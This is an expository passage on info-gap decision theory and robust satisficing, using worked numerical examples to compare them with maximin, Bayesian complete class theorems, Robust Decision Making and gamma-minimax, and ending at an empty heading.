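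In this version, if the experimenter revealed that the second urn held exactly 50 white balls, both urns would be certain to meet a requirement of 0.4, so a robust satisficer would, oddly, have no reason to prefer 50 white balls to 49. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, avoids this with a version that also allows some error in the known urn's probabilities, because people may have only a vague sense of what a difference of two percentage points means. He gives the unknown urn a larger error weight. When white wins, the curves then cross at a very low robustness. He expects most people to want more robustness than that, and so to choose the known urn.

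The standard explanation of Ellsberg's result is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of betting on unknown odds. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's well-known 1989 model of it, the chooser considers a range of probabilities and values each bet by the worst of them. If she thinks the unknown urn has between 40 and 60 white balls, she treats it as a 0.4 chance for either colour, so she prefers the known urn whether its chance of winning is 0.51 or 0.49.

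The two accounts predict the same choices here, but Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that participants consider a range of probabilities, while Ben-Haim assumes that they have a requirement to meet. His assumption is harder to justify in this experiment, because participants risk no money and have no obvious requirement. He suggests that the requirement is psychological, such as an aspiration for reward or a wish not to look foolish. An experimenter could test his account by changing what participants need without changing the urns. This should not affect the choices of someone who only looks at the worst probability. Ben-Haim relies instead on Ellsberg's original pattern of choices, and he accepts that his explanation does not invalidate the others.

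### Who sets the requirement

Whoever sets the requirement can settle the choice. A manager who wants A can tell her board that the firm needs 6.5, and one who wants B can say that it needs 5.5. Neither has to change an estimate or an error weight. In the farming example, a planner who favours the new method need only ask for a survival probability of 0.96 instead of 0.95. The requirement is a matter of judgement unless a regulator or lender fixes it. *Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt 2013), which applies the method to an invasive moth in California, says that what counts as adequate is "user defined".

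One reply is that people facing severe uncertainty often know what they need better than they know how wrong their models could be. Ben-Haim makes this point when he compares robust satisficing with min-max, where the chooser has to specify how large the errors may be. The reply is convincing for a family that needs a certain amount of grain or a firm that has to repay a loan, but less so for a government choosing an acceptable rate of inflation, where the requirement is itself in dispute.

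Defenders can also reply that drawing the whole curve for each option lets everyone see that the choice between A and B changes at a requirement of 6. People who need 3, 4 and 5 can then agree on B without agreeing on a requirement. If the manager announces a requirement of 6.5, her board can ask why 5.5 would not be enough. An outcome optimizer who only recommends A gives the board no requirement to question. A Bayesian could be equally open, though, by showing how her choice changes with her prior distribution.

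The graph shows less about the error weights, because the analyst has to fix them before drawing it. If she lowers A's weight from 4 to 2, the crossing moves from a requirement of 6 to one of 4, and someone who needs 5 should then choose A instead of B. That choice changes at a weight of 2.5, which a single pair of lines does not show. To show how much depends on the weights, the analyst would have to redraw the graph for several values.

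Ben-Haim also allows a chooser to settle on her requirement after seeing the curves, rather than starting from a known need. She might then be deciding between A with a requirement of 6.5, which tolerates errors up to a horizon of 0.875, and B with a requirement of 5, which tolerates errors up to 2. Robust satisficing ranks options for a given requirement, so it does not determine whether the extra 1.5 of reward is worth the lost robustness.

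## The objection that info-gap is maximin under another name

In the 2006 edition of his main book, Ben-Haim called info-gap theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty" because it models uncertainty as an information gap instead of a probability. Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, objected that Wald had already done without probabilities in 1945. He argued, using a few lines of algebra, that info-gap robustness is a special case of Wald's maximin. Sniedovich, who calls info-gap a "voodoo decision theory", launched a campaign at the end of 2006 to stop it spreading in Australia, where ecologists were using it.

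Sniedovich (2007) introduces maximin with an example in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*. A stranger leaves four envelopes on a doorstep, with a note saying that the householder may open one and keep the money. Each envelope lists the sums it might contain. The first lists 10, 20, 300 and 786 dollars. The second lists 2 dollars and five sums between about 100,000 and 500 million. The third lists 201 and 202, and the fourth lists only 200. Under maximin, the householder compares the smallest sum on each list and chooses the third envelope, which is sure to contain at least 201 dollars. Sniedovich describes the rule as extremely conservative.

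He presents maximin as a game. The chooser makes a decision d. An imaginary opponent, Nature, then picks the state s that is worst for her from a set S(d), and she receives the payoff f(d, s). The value of the game is

max over d of [ min over s in S(d) of f(d, s) ]

In a maximin model, the set of states Nature can choose from can depend on the chooser's decision, and the payoff can be any number, even one that doesn't measure money or another reward. Sniedovich's proof uses both properties.

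### A game with the horizon as the payoff

In Sniedovich's version of the game, the chooser names an option q and a horizon h. In effect she claims that q will meet the requirement r for every possibility up to h. Nature then picks any u from U(h), trying to prove her wrong. The payoff is

f(q, h, u) = h if R(q, u) ≥ r

f(q, h, u) = −∞ if R(q, u) < r

The first step in solving the game is to find the worst payoff Nature can force for each pair (q, h). If q meets the requirement at every u in U(h), that payoff is h. If q fails it at even one u, Nature picks that u and the payoff is −∞.

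Now hold q fixed and let the chooser pick the best horizon for it. She wants h to be as large as possible, but a horizon that is too large brings the penalty. She therefore names the greatest h at which every possibility meets the requirement:

max over h of [ min over u in U(h) of f(q, h, u) ] = max { h : R(q, u) ≥ r for all u in U(h) } = ĥ(q, r)

The right-hand side is Ben-Haim's definition of robustness. The chooser then picks the option with the largest value, which is what a robust satisficer does.

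For options A and B with a requirement of 4, some of the possible moves give these results:

| Option | Horizon named | Least reward | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| A | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| A | 2 | 2 | −∞ |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | −∞ |

The best move is to name B with a horizon of 3, and 3 is B's robustness.

The penalty of −∞ comes from Sniedovich's *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011). His 2007 proof uses a penalty of 0. The two versions differ only for an option that misses the requirement even if the estimate is right, as B does at a requirement of 8. A penalty of 0 then gives B a value of 0, which matches Ben-Haim's convention that such an option has a robustness of 0.

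The maximin solution doesn't depend on letting the chooser decide which set Nature picks from, a feature that may look like a trick but that Sniedovich calls a mere technicality. Suppose instead that Nature picks from all possibilities and the chooser's payoff is h whenever u falls outside U(h). Nature then gains nothing by going outside the set, so the solution is the same.

The 2011 paper proves a more general theorem that covers any problem of maximizing a quantity subject to a condition that must hold for every possibility in a set. Examples include info-gap robustness and a method for designing structures under uncertainty that the engineer M. Lombardi published in 1998. Sniedovich calls these "maximin models in disguise".

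### Whether robustness has a worst case

In 1999 Ben-Haim wrote that his method is "emphatically not a worst-case analysis". He argued that there is no worst case because the sets in an info-gap model grow without limit, so any bad event is followed by a more extreme one at a larger horizon of uncertainty. Sniedovich's web page *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, which he was still extending in 2009, quotes this passage and finds nearly the same argument in both editions of Ben-Haim's book. This contradicts Sniedovich's 2007 claim that neither edition mentions worst-case analysis.

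Sniedovich answers that Ben-Haim misidentifies the worst case. In the game above, the requirement is either met or not, so failing to meet it is the worst case. If the chooser needs 4, a reward of 3.9 and a loss of 1,000 count equally as failures. The horizon may be unlimited in the info-gap model, but the requirement limits how large a horizon the chooser can safely name.

He also denies that a chooser must know the worst case before applying maximin, since finding it is part of the calculation. In his example, the chooser picks x, Nature picks y, and the loss is x² − y². Both may pick any number, so Nature's choices are unbounded, but the game still has a solution. For any x, the loss is greatest when y = 0, where it equals x², and the chooser minimizes this by picking x = 0.

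The example works because the loss cannot exceed x², however large the uncertainty. If the rewards of A and B have no lower limit, they cannot be ranked by their worst rewards without a bound on the uncertainty. Ben-Haim's point is therefore correct about maximin applied to rewards, but it does not affect Sniedovich's theorem, where the payoff is the horizon of uncertainty.

### The radius of stability

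Robustness also has a forerunner in numerical analysis. Computers solve many differential equations in small steps, and a formula for taking these steps is stable if errors do not build up from one step to the next. In 1962 W. E. Milne and R. R. Reynolds defined the "radius of stability" of such a formula as the radius of the largest circle around the origin of the complex plane inside which the formula remains stable. Each point in the plane is a possible value of a number that depends on the equation and the step size. Control engineers later used the same idea to ask what is the smallest disturbance that would make a system unstable.

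In general, let p′ be the nominal value of some parameter, and let B(ρ, p′) be the ball of radius ρ around it. The radius of stability is

ρ(p′) = max { ρ : every p in B(ρ, p′) is stable }

The radius becomes info-gap robustness when p′ is the nominal estimate ũ, the ball is U(h), and a value counts as stable if the option meets the requirement there. For example, if the requirement is 4, A's stable rewards are those of at least 4. A's estimated reward is 10, so it can fall by 6 and remain stable. Dividing 6 by A's error weight of 4 gives A's robustness, 1.5.

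Info-gap sets can be lopsided, or grow faster at some horizons than at others, so they need not be balls in the ordinary sense. But any nested family lets us define the distance from ũ to u as the smallest h whose set contains u. U(h) is then the set of all u within distance h of ũ, so the definitions still match.

Sniedovich adds that when the unknown is a single number, the info-gap model is superfluous because the ordinary distance from the estimate is enough. This is true if the outcomes of all the options depend on that one number, since an error weight would divide every robustness by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But A and B have separate unknown rewards, and when the requirement is 4, B ranks first only because of the error weights. Neither the radius of stability nor Sniedovich's theorem helps in choosing these weights.

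Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, combines the two results that robustness is an instance of maximin and that this instance is equivalent to the radius of stability. From this he also argues that the method is local because it examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate, which would be a fault even if the theory were new.

He finds precedents for other parts of the theory too. The trade-off between robustness and the requirement is what economists and engineers call a Pareto frontier, a set of combinations in which nobody can have more of one good thing without giving up some of the other. An analyst can draw this frontier with maximin alone, by finding the best worst reward at each horizon:

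r*(h) = max over q of [ min over u in U(h) of R(q, u) ]

For A and B, r*(h) is the larger of 10 − 4h and 7 − h. It follows A's line up to a horizon of 1 and B's line after that. This is the upper edge of the graph of crossing robustness curves, and drawing it doesn't require info-gap theory.

Opportuneness has a similar counterpart, in which Nature cooperates with the chooser. The chooser names a horizon, trying to keep it small, and Nature looks for a possibility within it that delivers the windfall. Decision theorists have discussed such optimistic rules since Leonid Hurwicz combined optimism and pessimism in a single index in 1951, but few of these theorists recommend optimism on its own.

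Ben-Haim's 2006 claim that info-gap is radically different from all current theories was wrong as worded. Wald's rule already used no probabilities, and the radius of stability already measured how far a value can move from a nominal point before a condition fails. A narrower claim could survive these precedents, namely that people facing severe uncertainty should choose by this radius, with a requirement based on what they need. That is a claim about how to decide, and neither the theorem nor the radius of stability shows that it is false or that someone else made it first.

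### The modeller and the decision maker

By 2011 Ben-Haim distinguished robust satisficing from maximin less sharply than he had before. In his paper on when robustness is a good probabilistic bet, he describes the two rules as "very closely related" and says that each can represent the other. He calls this the modeller's equivalence, because it concerns someone describing a choice they have observed. He argues that the rules can still recommend different options to a person who has yet to choose, which he calls the decision maker's preference. He writes "min-max" for maximin because he works with losses.

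His treatment of the equivalence is "brief and intuitive", but there is a short proof. Suppose a robust satisficer with requirement r chooses q, whose robustness is h. At horizon h, the worst outcome of q is still at least r, while the worst outcome of every less robust option is below r. A maximin chooser whose error bound is h would therefore also choose q. For example, a robust satisficer who requires a reward of 4 picks B, which has a robustness of 3. At an error bound of 3, the worst rewards are −2 for A and 4 for B, so a maximin chooser also picks B.

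In the other direction, suppose a maximin chooser with bound h picks q, whose worst outcome is m. If the requirement is m, q meets it up to at least h, and every option with a lower worst outcome fails somewhere within h, so q has the greatest robustness. For example, at a bound of 2 the worst rewards are 2 for A and 5 for B, so maximin picks B. At a requirement of 5 the robustnesses are 1.25 for A and 2 for B, so info-gap also picks B.

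Both proofs set aside ties and options with unlimited robustness. They also let the modeller choose the missing input afterwards. For the first direction, Sniedovich agrees that some bound would make ordinary maximin reproduce the info-gap choice, but points out that nobody knows this "magic value" before calculating the robustness. Solving his own game yields this value, because the chooser also picks the horizon.

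A person who has to decide cannot choose her inputs to fit a known answer. Suppose she believes that the errors may reach a horizon of 2, and she needs a reward of 6.5. Maximin uses the bound. The worst rewards are

A: 10 − 4 × 2 = 2

B: 7 − 2 = 5

so maximin picks B. Robust satisficing uses the requirement. The robustnesses are

A: (10 − 6.5)/4 = 0.875

B: 7 − 6.5 = 0.5

so robust satisficing picks A. She has the same estimates and error weights in both calculations, but the rules recommend different options.

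Ben-Haim argues that A is the better choice for someone who cannot survive on less than 6.5, because the 5 that B guarantees is not enough. He adds that she will survive more often with A when robustness and the probability of success rank the options in the same way. His reasoning depends on treating every shortfall as equally bad. If 5 would leave her hungry and 2 would kill her, she has a good reason to take B, and a single requirement of 6.5 does not describe what she needs.

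### When the two rules disagree

The robustness curves of A and B cross at a requirement of 6 and a horizon of 1, which gives four cases:

| | Requirement below 6 | Requirement above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound below 1 | Maximin picks A, robust satisficing picks B | Both pick A |
| Error bound above 1 | Both pick B | Maximin picks B, robust satisficing picks A |

Ben-Haim's example belongs in the bottom right, where both options can fall below the required 6 within the bound.

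The top left is less favourable to Ben-Haim. Suppose the errors cannot exceed a horizon of 0.5, and the chooser needs 4. A will yield between 8 and 12, and B between 6.5 and 7.5. Both are certain to give her what she needs, and A is certain to give her more than B. Robust satisficing still picks B, because B would tolerate errors up to 3 and A only up to 1.5, even though she knows that errors this large cannot happen. Ben-Haim can reply that his method is for people facing severe uncertainty, and that someone who knows the bound is not. B's extra tolerance could be worth having if she is unsure of the bound, but she should use the bound if she trusts it.

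Robust satisficing and maximin choose the same option from any two when only one is sure to meet the requirement within the bound. That option's robustness is at least as large as the bound, and its worst outcome within the bound meets the requirement. The other option has a robustness smaller than the bound and a worst outcome that fails the requirement, so both rules reject it. The rules can disagree only when both options are sure to meet the requirement within the bound or neither is.

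### What each chooser has to know

Ben-Haim also defends the distinction by comparing the information that each rule needs. In 2008 he listed four differences, in a passage that Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* quotes at length. The first is that maximin requires knowing the greatest possible error in the model, while robust satisficing does not. Ben-Haim grants that an option's robustness does not measure how wrong the model actually is.

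His second point is that people usually know least about the greatest possible error. Someone who lacks a probability distribution may be unsure even of what is typical, and she will know less about the extremes. A maximin chooser who sets the bound badly will protect herself against the wrong worst case. His third point is that maximin makes the worst outcome as good as possible, whether or not that is good enough. In Sniedovich's envelope example, maximin still selects the third envelope, which cannot contain more than 202 dollars, even if the householder must pay a debt of 250. His fourth point is that the two rules can lead to different decisions.

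The information people have varies with the problem. An engineer may have a building code that specifies the wind a bridge must withstand, so she can look for the design with the lowest stress in that wind. Maximin is the natural rule for her, while robust satisficing is the natural rule for a firm with a loan to repay.

The contrast is weaker once the chooser has to decide whether an option is good enough to accept. To rank A above B at a requirement of 6.5, she does not need to know how large the errors may be. But A's robustness is only 0.875, and if she thinks errors of 2 are realistic, she may prefer to look for a third option or find a way to lower her requirement. That judgement requires some idea of the size of the errors, which Ben-Haim says she lacks. He can still say that a rough idea is enough, while a maximin chooser must commit to a bound. A maximin chooser could reply that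 she can try several bounds, just as the robust satisficer tries several requirements, and use the frontier r*(h) to see where her choice changes.

### Inclusion and difference

Sniedovich regards the worked disagreement as a mistake. In his view Ben-Haim compared info-gap theory with the wrong instance of maximin, the one with a fixed bound and the reward as its payoff. The right instance has the horizon as its payoff, and it always agrees with robust satisficing. He compares the error to claiming that linear equations are not a special case of quadratic ones because 2x − 1 = 0 has the solution 1/2 while 2x − 1 − x² = 0 has the solution 1. The second equation merely has the wrong coefficient for x². When the programme of a 2010 workshop in Durham repeated Ben-Haim's distinction, Sniedovich responded with a page called *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*

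He is right that the disagreement does not refute his theorem, which proves that robust satisficing is a maximin model in his sense. But that sense is very broad. Outcome optimization is also an instance of maximin if Nature's set contains only the nominal estimate. So is expected utility, if the payoff is the expected utility of the decision and Nature has only one move. Neither rule shares maximin's pessimism, so being a maximin model in this sense cannot settle whether a rule is a good one.

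The inclusion of info-gap theory in maximin is more informative than these trivial cases. Ben-Haim defines robustness using the least reward in each set, so worst-case reasoning is part of the method as he wrote it. Sniedovich can fairly ask info-gap users to study what others have learned about maximin, including its tendency to be too cautious. But the caution of robust satisficing depends on the required reward. For example, a chooser who needs a reward of 9 takes A, even though A has the lower worst reward at every horizon above 1.

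In a 2011 entry in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich says there is no real controversy because the discussion concerns only two simple mathematical models. That is true of the formal question. The remaining dispute is whether two rules covered by one formula are different theories if they need different information. Info-gap theory is a small part of maximin if a theory of choice is a mathematical form. But the two differ if a theory is advice about what to find out and what to aim for, because maximin requires people to establish how bad things could get and info-gap requires them to establish what they need. The chooser with a bound of 2 and a requirement of 6.5 knows both, and to decide between A and B she has to judge whether a reward of 5 would be any better for her than a reward of 2.

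## The probabilists' objections

Sniedovich complained that info-gap theory repeats an older way of choosing without probabilities. Probabilists, most of them Bayesians, doubt that anyone can choose well without probabilities. They think a person who follows a sensible rule is already acting on some probability distribution, whether or not she writes it down.

### The priors behind admissible choices

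Wald himself provided the mathematical support for this view. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) studied rules that tell a statistician what to do after each possible observation. The risk of a rule is its expected loss, which depends on the true state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk that is no greater in any state and smaller in at least one. A Bayes rule minimizes the average risk under some prior distribution over the states. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, for every rule that is not a Bayes rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no greater in any state. Statisticians call such results complete class theorems, because a person can consider only Bayes rules without missing a better rule.

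The idea is easiest to see with two states. In the good state the estimates for A and B are right. In the bad state the errors have reached a horizon of 2. Add an option C, and the possibility of tossing a coin between A and B:

| Choice | Reward in the good state | Reward in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 3 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 8.5 on average | 3.5 on average |

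If the bad state has probability p, the expected rewards are 10 − 8p for A, 7 − 2p for B and 8 − 5p for C. A is best when p is below 0.5 and B when it is above. C beats A only if p is more than 2/3, and beats B only if p is less than 1/3, so no prior makes C best. The coin toss dominates C, although neither A nor B does so alone.

The usual proof is geometric, and *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) contains a version of it. Each option is a point whose coordinates are its rewards in the good state and the bad state. Choosing between options by tossing coins with different biases fills in the lines between the points. The admissible choices lie on the upper right edge of the resulting shape. Every point on that edge has a straight line through it with the whole shape on one side. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two states, which is a prior. The line through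 A and B weights the two states equally.

With finitely many states, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, as Duanmu and Roy (2016) recount in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) adds the proviso that the prior may have to give some states no weight. With infinitely many states, an admissible rule may not be a Bayes rule. Suppose someone measures a length with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve, and the penalty is the square of her error. Reporting the unadjusted reading is admissible, but it is not a Bayes rule for any ordinary prior, because any such prior would pull some readings towards the values it weights more heavily. The rule needs a prior that spreads equal weight along an infinite line, so the weights add up to infinity instead of 1. According to Duanmu and Roy, every admissible rule is again a Bayes rule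 if the risks vary continuously and the set of states is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded.

The info-gap sets for A and B grow without limit, so this version of the theorem doesn't cover them. This is a weak defence of info-gap theory, because an analyst could satisfy the condition by cutting the rewards off at some absurdly low figure. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) also contains a proof that needs no such condition, if the prior may use infinitely small weights. Saying that the uncertainty is Knightian doesn't help either. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, even if she uses minmax and doesn't have expected-utility preferences.

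The theorem shows that each admissible choice is best under some prior, but it doesn't help a person with no prior choose between A and B, since both are admissible. It doesn't fix the utility function either. A robust satisficer picks B if she needs a reward of 4 and A if she needs 9. If utility is simply the reward, she seems to think the bad state at least as likely as not when she needs 4, and at most as likely as not when she needs 9, although her evidence is the same. If utility is 1 for meeting the requirement and 0 for missing it, any prior that gives both states some chance explains both choices, because B meets a requirement of 4 in both states while A meets it only in the good one, and only A can meet a requirement of 9, which it does in the good state.

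Some Bayesians make the stronger claim that anyone who does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose dominated options and should adopt a prior to avoid this. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim establishes it. Wald's theorem does give the Bayesian a useful question, though. If someone picks B over A and cares about the size of the reward, the Bayesian can ask whether she would really put the chance of the bad state at a half or more.

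### Counting futures

Another objection is that people who claim to avoid probabilities bring them back when they call an option good in a wide range of cases. Mogensen and Thorstad develop this objection in *Tough enough?* against Robust Decision Making, a method for long-term policy that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions, record how each policy performs, and use algorithms to find the conditions in which a policy fails. Lempert and colleagues call a policy robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

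In 2000 Robalino and Lempert used the method to compare three climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. Their model simulated the energy choices of a varied population and had too many possible settings to try them all, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 combinations to represent the rest. The analysts then varied the five settings that mattered most. They measured each policy's regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best policy in each future. They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technologies brought increasing returns to scale or people learned about them by adopting them. The last step in such an analysis is to search the full range of settings for futures that overturn the recommendation.

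The number of simulated futures in which a policy does well depends on how the analyst sampled them. If she had sampled twice as many futures with severe climate damage, policies that cope with such damage would have done well in more futures. To call one range of futures wider than another, she needs a measure of how much each part counts. Exactly one future will happen, so Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that such a measure is really a probability.

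The history of the idea gives the probabilists some support. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta defined the robustness of an initial decision as the share of acceptable long-run plans that it leaves open. They noted that ranking decisions this way is the same as treating all the plans as equally likely and valuing acceptable ones at 1 and others at 0. Lempert has named Martin Starr's domain criterion, published in 1966, as an inspiration. It gives equal weight to every possible probability distribution over the states and picks the option that is best under the largest share of them.

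The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that weighting several distributions yields a single distribution. If an analyst gives equal weight to two distributions, one that puts the chance of severe climate damage at 0.2 and another that puts it at 0.6, her own probability of severe damage is 0.4, although she said she could not give such a figure.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply based on the view, held by some philosophers, that when evidence is poor, the right state of mind is a set of distributions, none of which is correct. A measure over that set isn't a probability, because its members are not rival possibilities of which one is true. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, since writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities unknown, which implies that correct ones exist. The reply also does not help an analyst who counts futures instead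 of distributions.

### What makes horizons comparable

In the 2020 working-paper version of *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad set info-gap theory aside to keep the discussion simple. Their objection, in the form they gave it, doesn't apply to the theory, because robustness is a distance and doesn't depend on counting cases. An option that meets the requirement everywhere except in one narrow band of errors just beyond a horizon of 1 has a robustness of 1. With a requirement of 4, B fails for every downward error beyond 3, but its robustness is 3, so a robust satisficer prefers it. Someone who measured the share of errors that each option survives, over a wide enough range, would prefer the option with the narrow band.

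A distance still needs a scale. The horizon has no natural unit, and it doesn't need one: replacing h by its square for every option would change the robustnesses but none of the rankings. But a given horizon has to mean the same thing for A as for B, and it is the error weights of 4 and 1 that have to ensure this. If the analyst used the fractional-error form instead, with the truth lying within a fraction h of each estimate, then at a requirement of 4 the robustnesses would be

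A: (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6

B: (7 − 4)/7 ≈ 0.43

and she would choose A instead of B. In this form an option's robustness is 1 − r/estimate, so the option with the highest estimate wins at every positive requirement that it can exceed, and robust satisficing always agrees with outcome optimization.

An analyst who treats an error of 4 in A as equivalent to an error of 1 in B might mean that the two errors are equally likely. That is a probability judgement, though a much weaker one than a distribution, because it doesn't specify whether such errors are common or rare. Ben-Haim's theorems linking robustness to the probability of success rest on conditions of this general kind. If the analyst means nothing about likelihood, it's hard to see why a larger horizon should matter to her. She could measure A in dollars and B in cents, give each a weight of 1, and find that at a requirement of 4 dollars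 A's robustness is 6 and B's is 300, but that would be no reason to choose B.

The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. Info-gap theory needs no distribution, but where the options depend on different unknowns, the analyst has to judge which errors are about equally believable. The student choosing a college also has to judge how believable the departure of Swarthmore's one biologist is compared with the departure of all three of Brown's.

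### Dominated options

Some philosophers also think poorly of satisficing because it seems to permit waste. In 1984 Michael Slote argued that a person may rationally sell her house for a large sum even if she would prefer a higher price and could get it with no extra effort. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the worry that robust satisficing might likewise permit a dominated option when several options are equally robust.

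Suppose that two options depend on the same unknown u, that the analyst uses one info-gap model for both, and that q pays at least as much as q′ whatever u turns out to be. Then the least reward from q in any set U(h) is at least the least reward from q′, so every horizon that is safe for q′ is also safe for q:

if R(q, u) ≥ R(q′, u) for all u, then ĥ(q, r) ≥ ĥ(q′, r)

A dominated option therefore never has more robustness than the option that dominates it, but the two can tie. If an option A⁺ pays the same as A when A pays 10 or less, and 1 more when A pays above 10, the two have the same least reward at every horizon and so the same robustness at every requirement up to 10. Opportuneness may break the tie. If the chooser hopes for 12, A⁺ can reach it at a horizon of 0.25 and A only at 0.5. But if A⁺ paid the extra 1 only when A paid between 10.4 and 10.8, both would reach 12 at 0.5, and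 neither robustness nor opportuneness would distinguish them.

Ellsberg's urns give a less artificial tie. Suppose a participant can bet on white from the urn with 49 white balls, or on either colour from the unknown urn. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that she can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which makes her chance of winning from the unknown urn exactly 0.5, whatever it contains. If she requires a chance of at least 0.4, the known urn and the coin toss both have unlimited robustness, so the method lets her choose the known urn, where her chance is 0.49.

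Under one shared model, the chooser can remedy this by first removing dominated options, which does not lower the best robustness available. Mogensen and Thorstad propose something similar when they treat robust satisfaction as a necessary condition of rational choice and use other considerations to break ties.

The guarantee fails if the analyst gives each option its own model. Suppose a new product would earn u + 1 and an old one u, where u is next year's demand, estimated at 10. An analyst who distrusts novelty might give the new product's earnings an error weight of 4 and the old one's a weight of 1. If she requires earnings of at least 4, the new product's robustness is (11 − 4)/4 = 1.75 and the old one's is (10 − 4)/1 = 6. She therefore keeps the old product, although the new one would earn more at any level of demand. Her mistake was to weight the errors in earnings separately when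 both products' earnings depend on the same demand.

Robustness to a fixed requirement has another good property, which is that adding an option to the list does not change the robustness of the others. Mogensen and Thorstad find that Robust Decision Making lacks this property when it defines a satisfactory result by its regret. If an analyst tolerates a regret of 3, an option that pays 7 is satisfactory in a future where the best option pays 10. If the analyst adds a third option that pays 12 in that future, the first option's regret rises to 5 and it is no longer satisfactory.

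Mogensen and Thorstad explain why this matters by treating each plausible distribution as a voter. If 60 per cent of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone, the combination wins. If the combination is then split into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30 per cent, and the tax alone wins with 40. Voters who approve every option above a fixed standard don't split their votes, so Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold to both regret and Starr's criterion. They add that other voting methods, without a threshold, might do better still.

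### Testing imported herds

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, applied info-gap theory and two probabilistic methods to the same problem. A herd of 250 animals arrives at customs, and officials must decide how many to test for disease. Testing m animals costs 1,000(m − 1)², or 81,000 for ten. If a diseased animal gets through, the loss is 10 million. If any animal tests positive, the officials destroy the herd at a cost of 100,000. The tests are almost perfect, which Troffaes and Gosling admit is unrealistic for most diseases. The unknown is the probability that an animal is infected, and they assume infections are independent.

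The Bayesian analysis used four prior distributions for the infection rate, with different averages, and minimized the expected loss. The info-gap analysis allowed the rate to lie anywhere between zero and h, set a limit on the expected loss, and looked for the number of tests that would keep the expected loss within that limit up to the largest h. All the options face the same unknown rate, so the largest h for each can be compared without any weights.

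Their last method takes every distribution that keeps the rate between zero and h, and rejects an option only if some other option has a lower expected loss under all of them. The options that remain are called maximal. Some of the results were:

| Method | What the analyst supplies | Animals to test |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Average rate of 0.0002, 0.0008 or 0.0016 | 2, 6 or 10 |
| Info-gap | Loss limit of 0.5, 2 or 3 million | 2, 6 or 10 |
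| Maximality | Highest rate of about 0.0002, 0.0009 or 0.0015 | 1–2, 1–6 or 1–10 |

With a loss limit of 3 million, testing ten animals is the most robust choice and stays within the limit for rates up to 0.00148. A Bayesian who assumes an average rate of 0.0016 also tests ten and expects to lose almost exactly 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling do not find this agreement surprising, because both analyses assume uncertainty of a similar order. Maximality allows the officials any number of tests from one to ten, and the info-gap choice is the most cautious of these.

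Troffaes and Gosling then proved that the overlap between info-gap and maximality was not a coincidence. Their first theorem concerns gamma-minimax, which picks the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions (for rewards, the rule is gamma-maximin). Let L*(h) be the lowest worst-case expected loss among the options at horizon h. If the requirement equals L*(h), and L* rises with any further increase in h, info-gap and gamma-minimax choose the same options. Unlike Sniedovich's theorem, this one does not change the loss function.

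Both conditions matter. Suppose the worst expected losses of two options at horizon h are h and 1 + h up to a horizon of 1, and 3 + h and 4 + h beyond it. With a limit of 3, both have a robustness of 1, so info-gap ranks them equally, but gamma-minimax picks the first because its worst expected loss is lower. Now suppose one option loses nothing up to a horizon of 1 and another loses nothing up to a horizon of 2. Gamma-minimax ranks them equally at a horizon of 1, while info-gap with a limit of 0 picks the second. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would make the gamma-minimax choice in the first case and the info-gap choice in the second.

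The other theorem states that if L* rises throughout the range from 0 to h, then for any limit between L*(0) and L*(h) that equals some value of L*, every info-gap choice is maximal at h. At the horizon where L* equals the limit, the info-gap choice is gamma-minimax. No other option can have a lower expected loss, by some fixed margin, under every distribution at that horizon, because its worst expected loss would then be lower too. The info-gap choice stays maximal at larger horizons because enlarging the set of distributions only makes it harder for another option to beat it under all of them.

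A probabilist who works with sets of distributions therefore has no grounds to reject an info-gap choice under these conditions. But maximality is a weak test, because it excludes an option only if another is better under every distribution in the set. Option A passes even against A⁺, because the two pay the same under any distribution in which A never pays more than 10.

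## Robust satisficing in operations research

Troffaes and Gosling compared info-gap theory with gamma-minimax, a rule popular among operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like stock levels, delivery routes and investments. They call it distributionally robust optimization. A planner who uses it must decide beforehand how far the truth may lie from her estimate, which Ben-Haim thinks people facing severe uncertainty cannot do. Some operations researchers also find this decision awkward and have developed an alternative. It keeps Ben-Haim's requirement, which they call a target, but measures robustness differently, so it can favour B where an info-gap analyst would choose A.

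### The size of the ball

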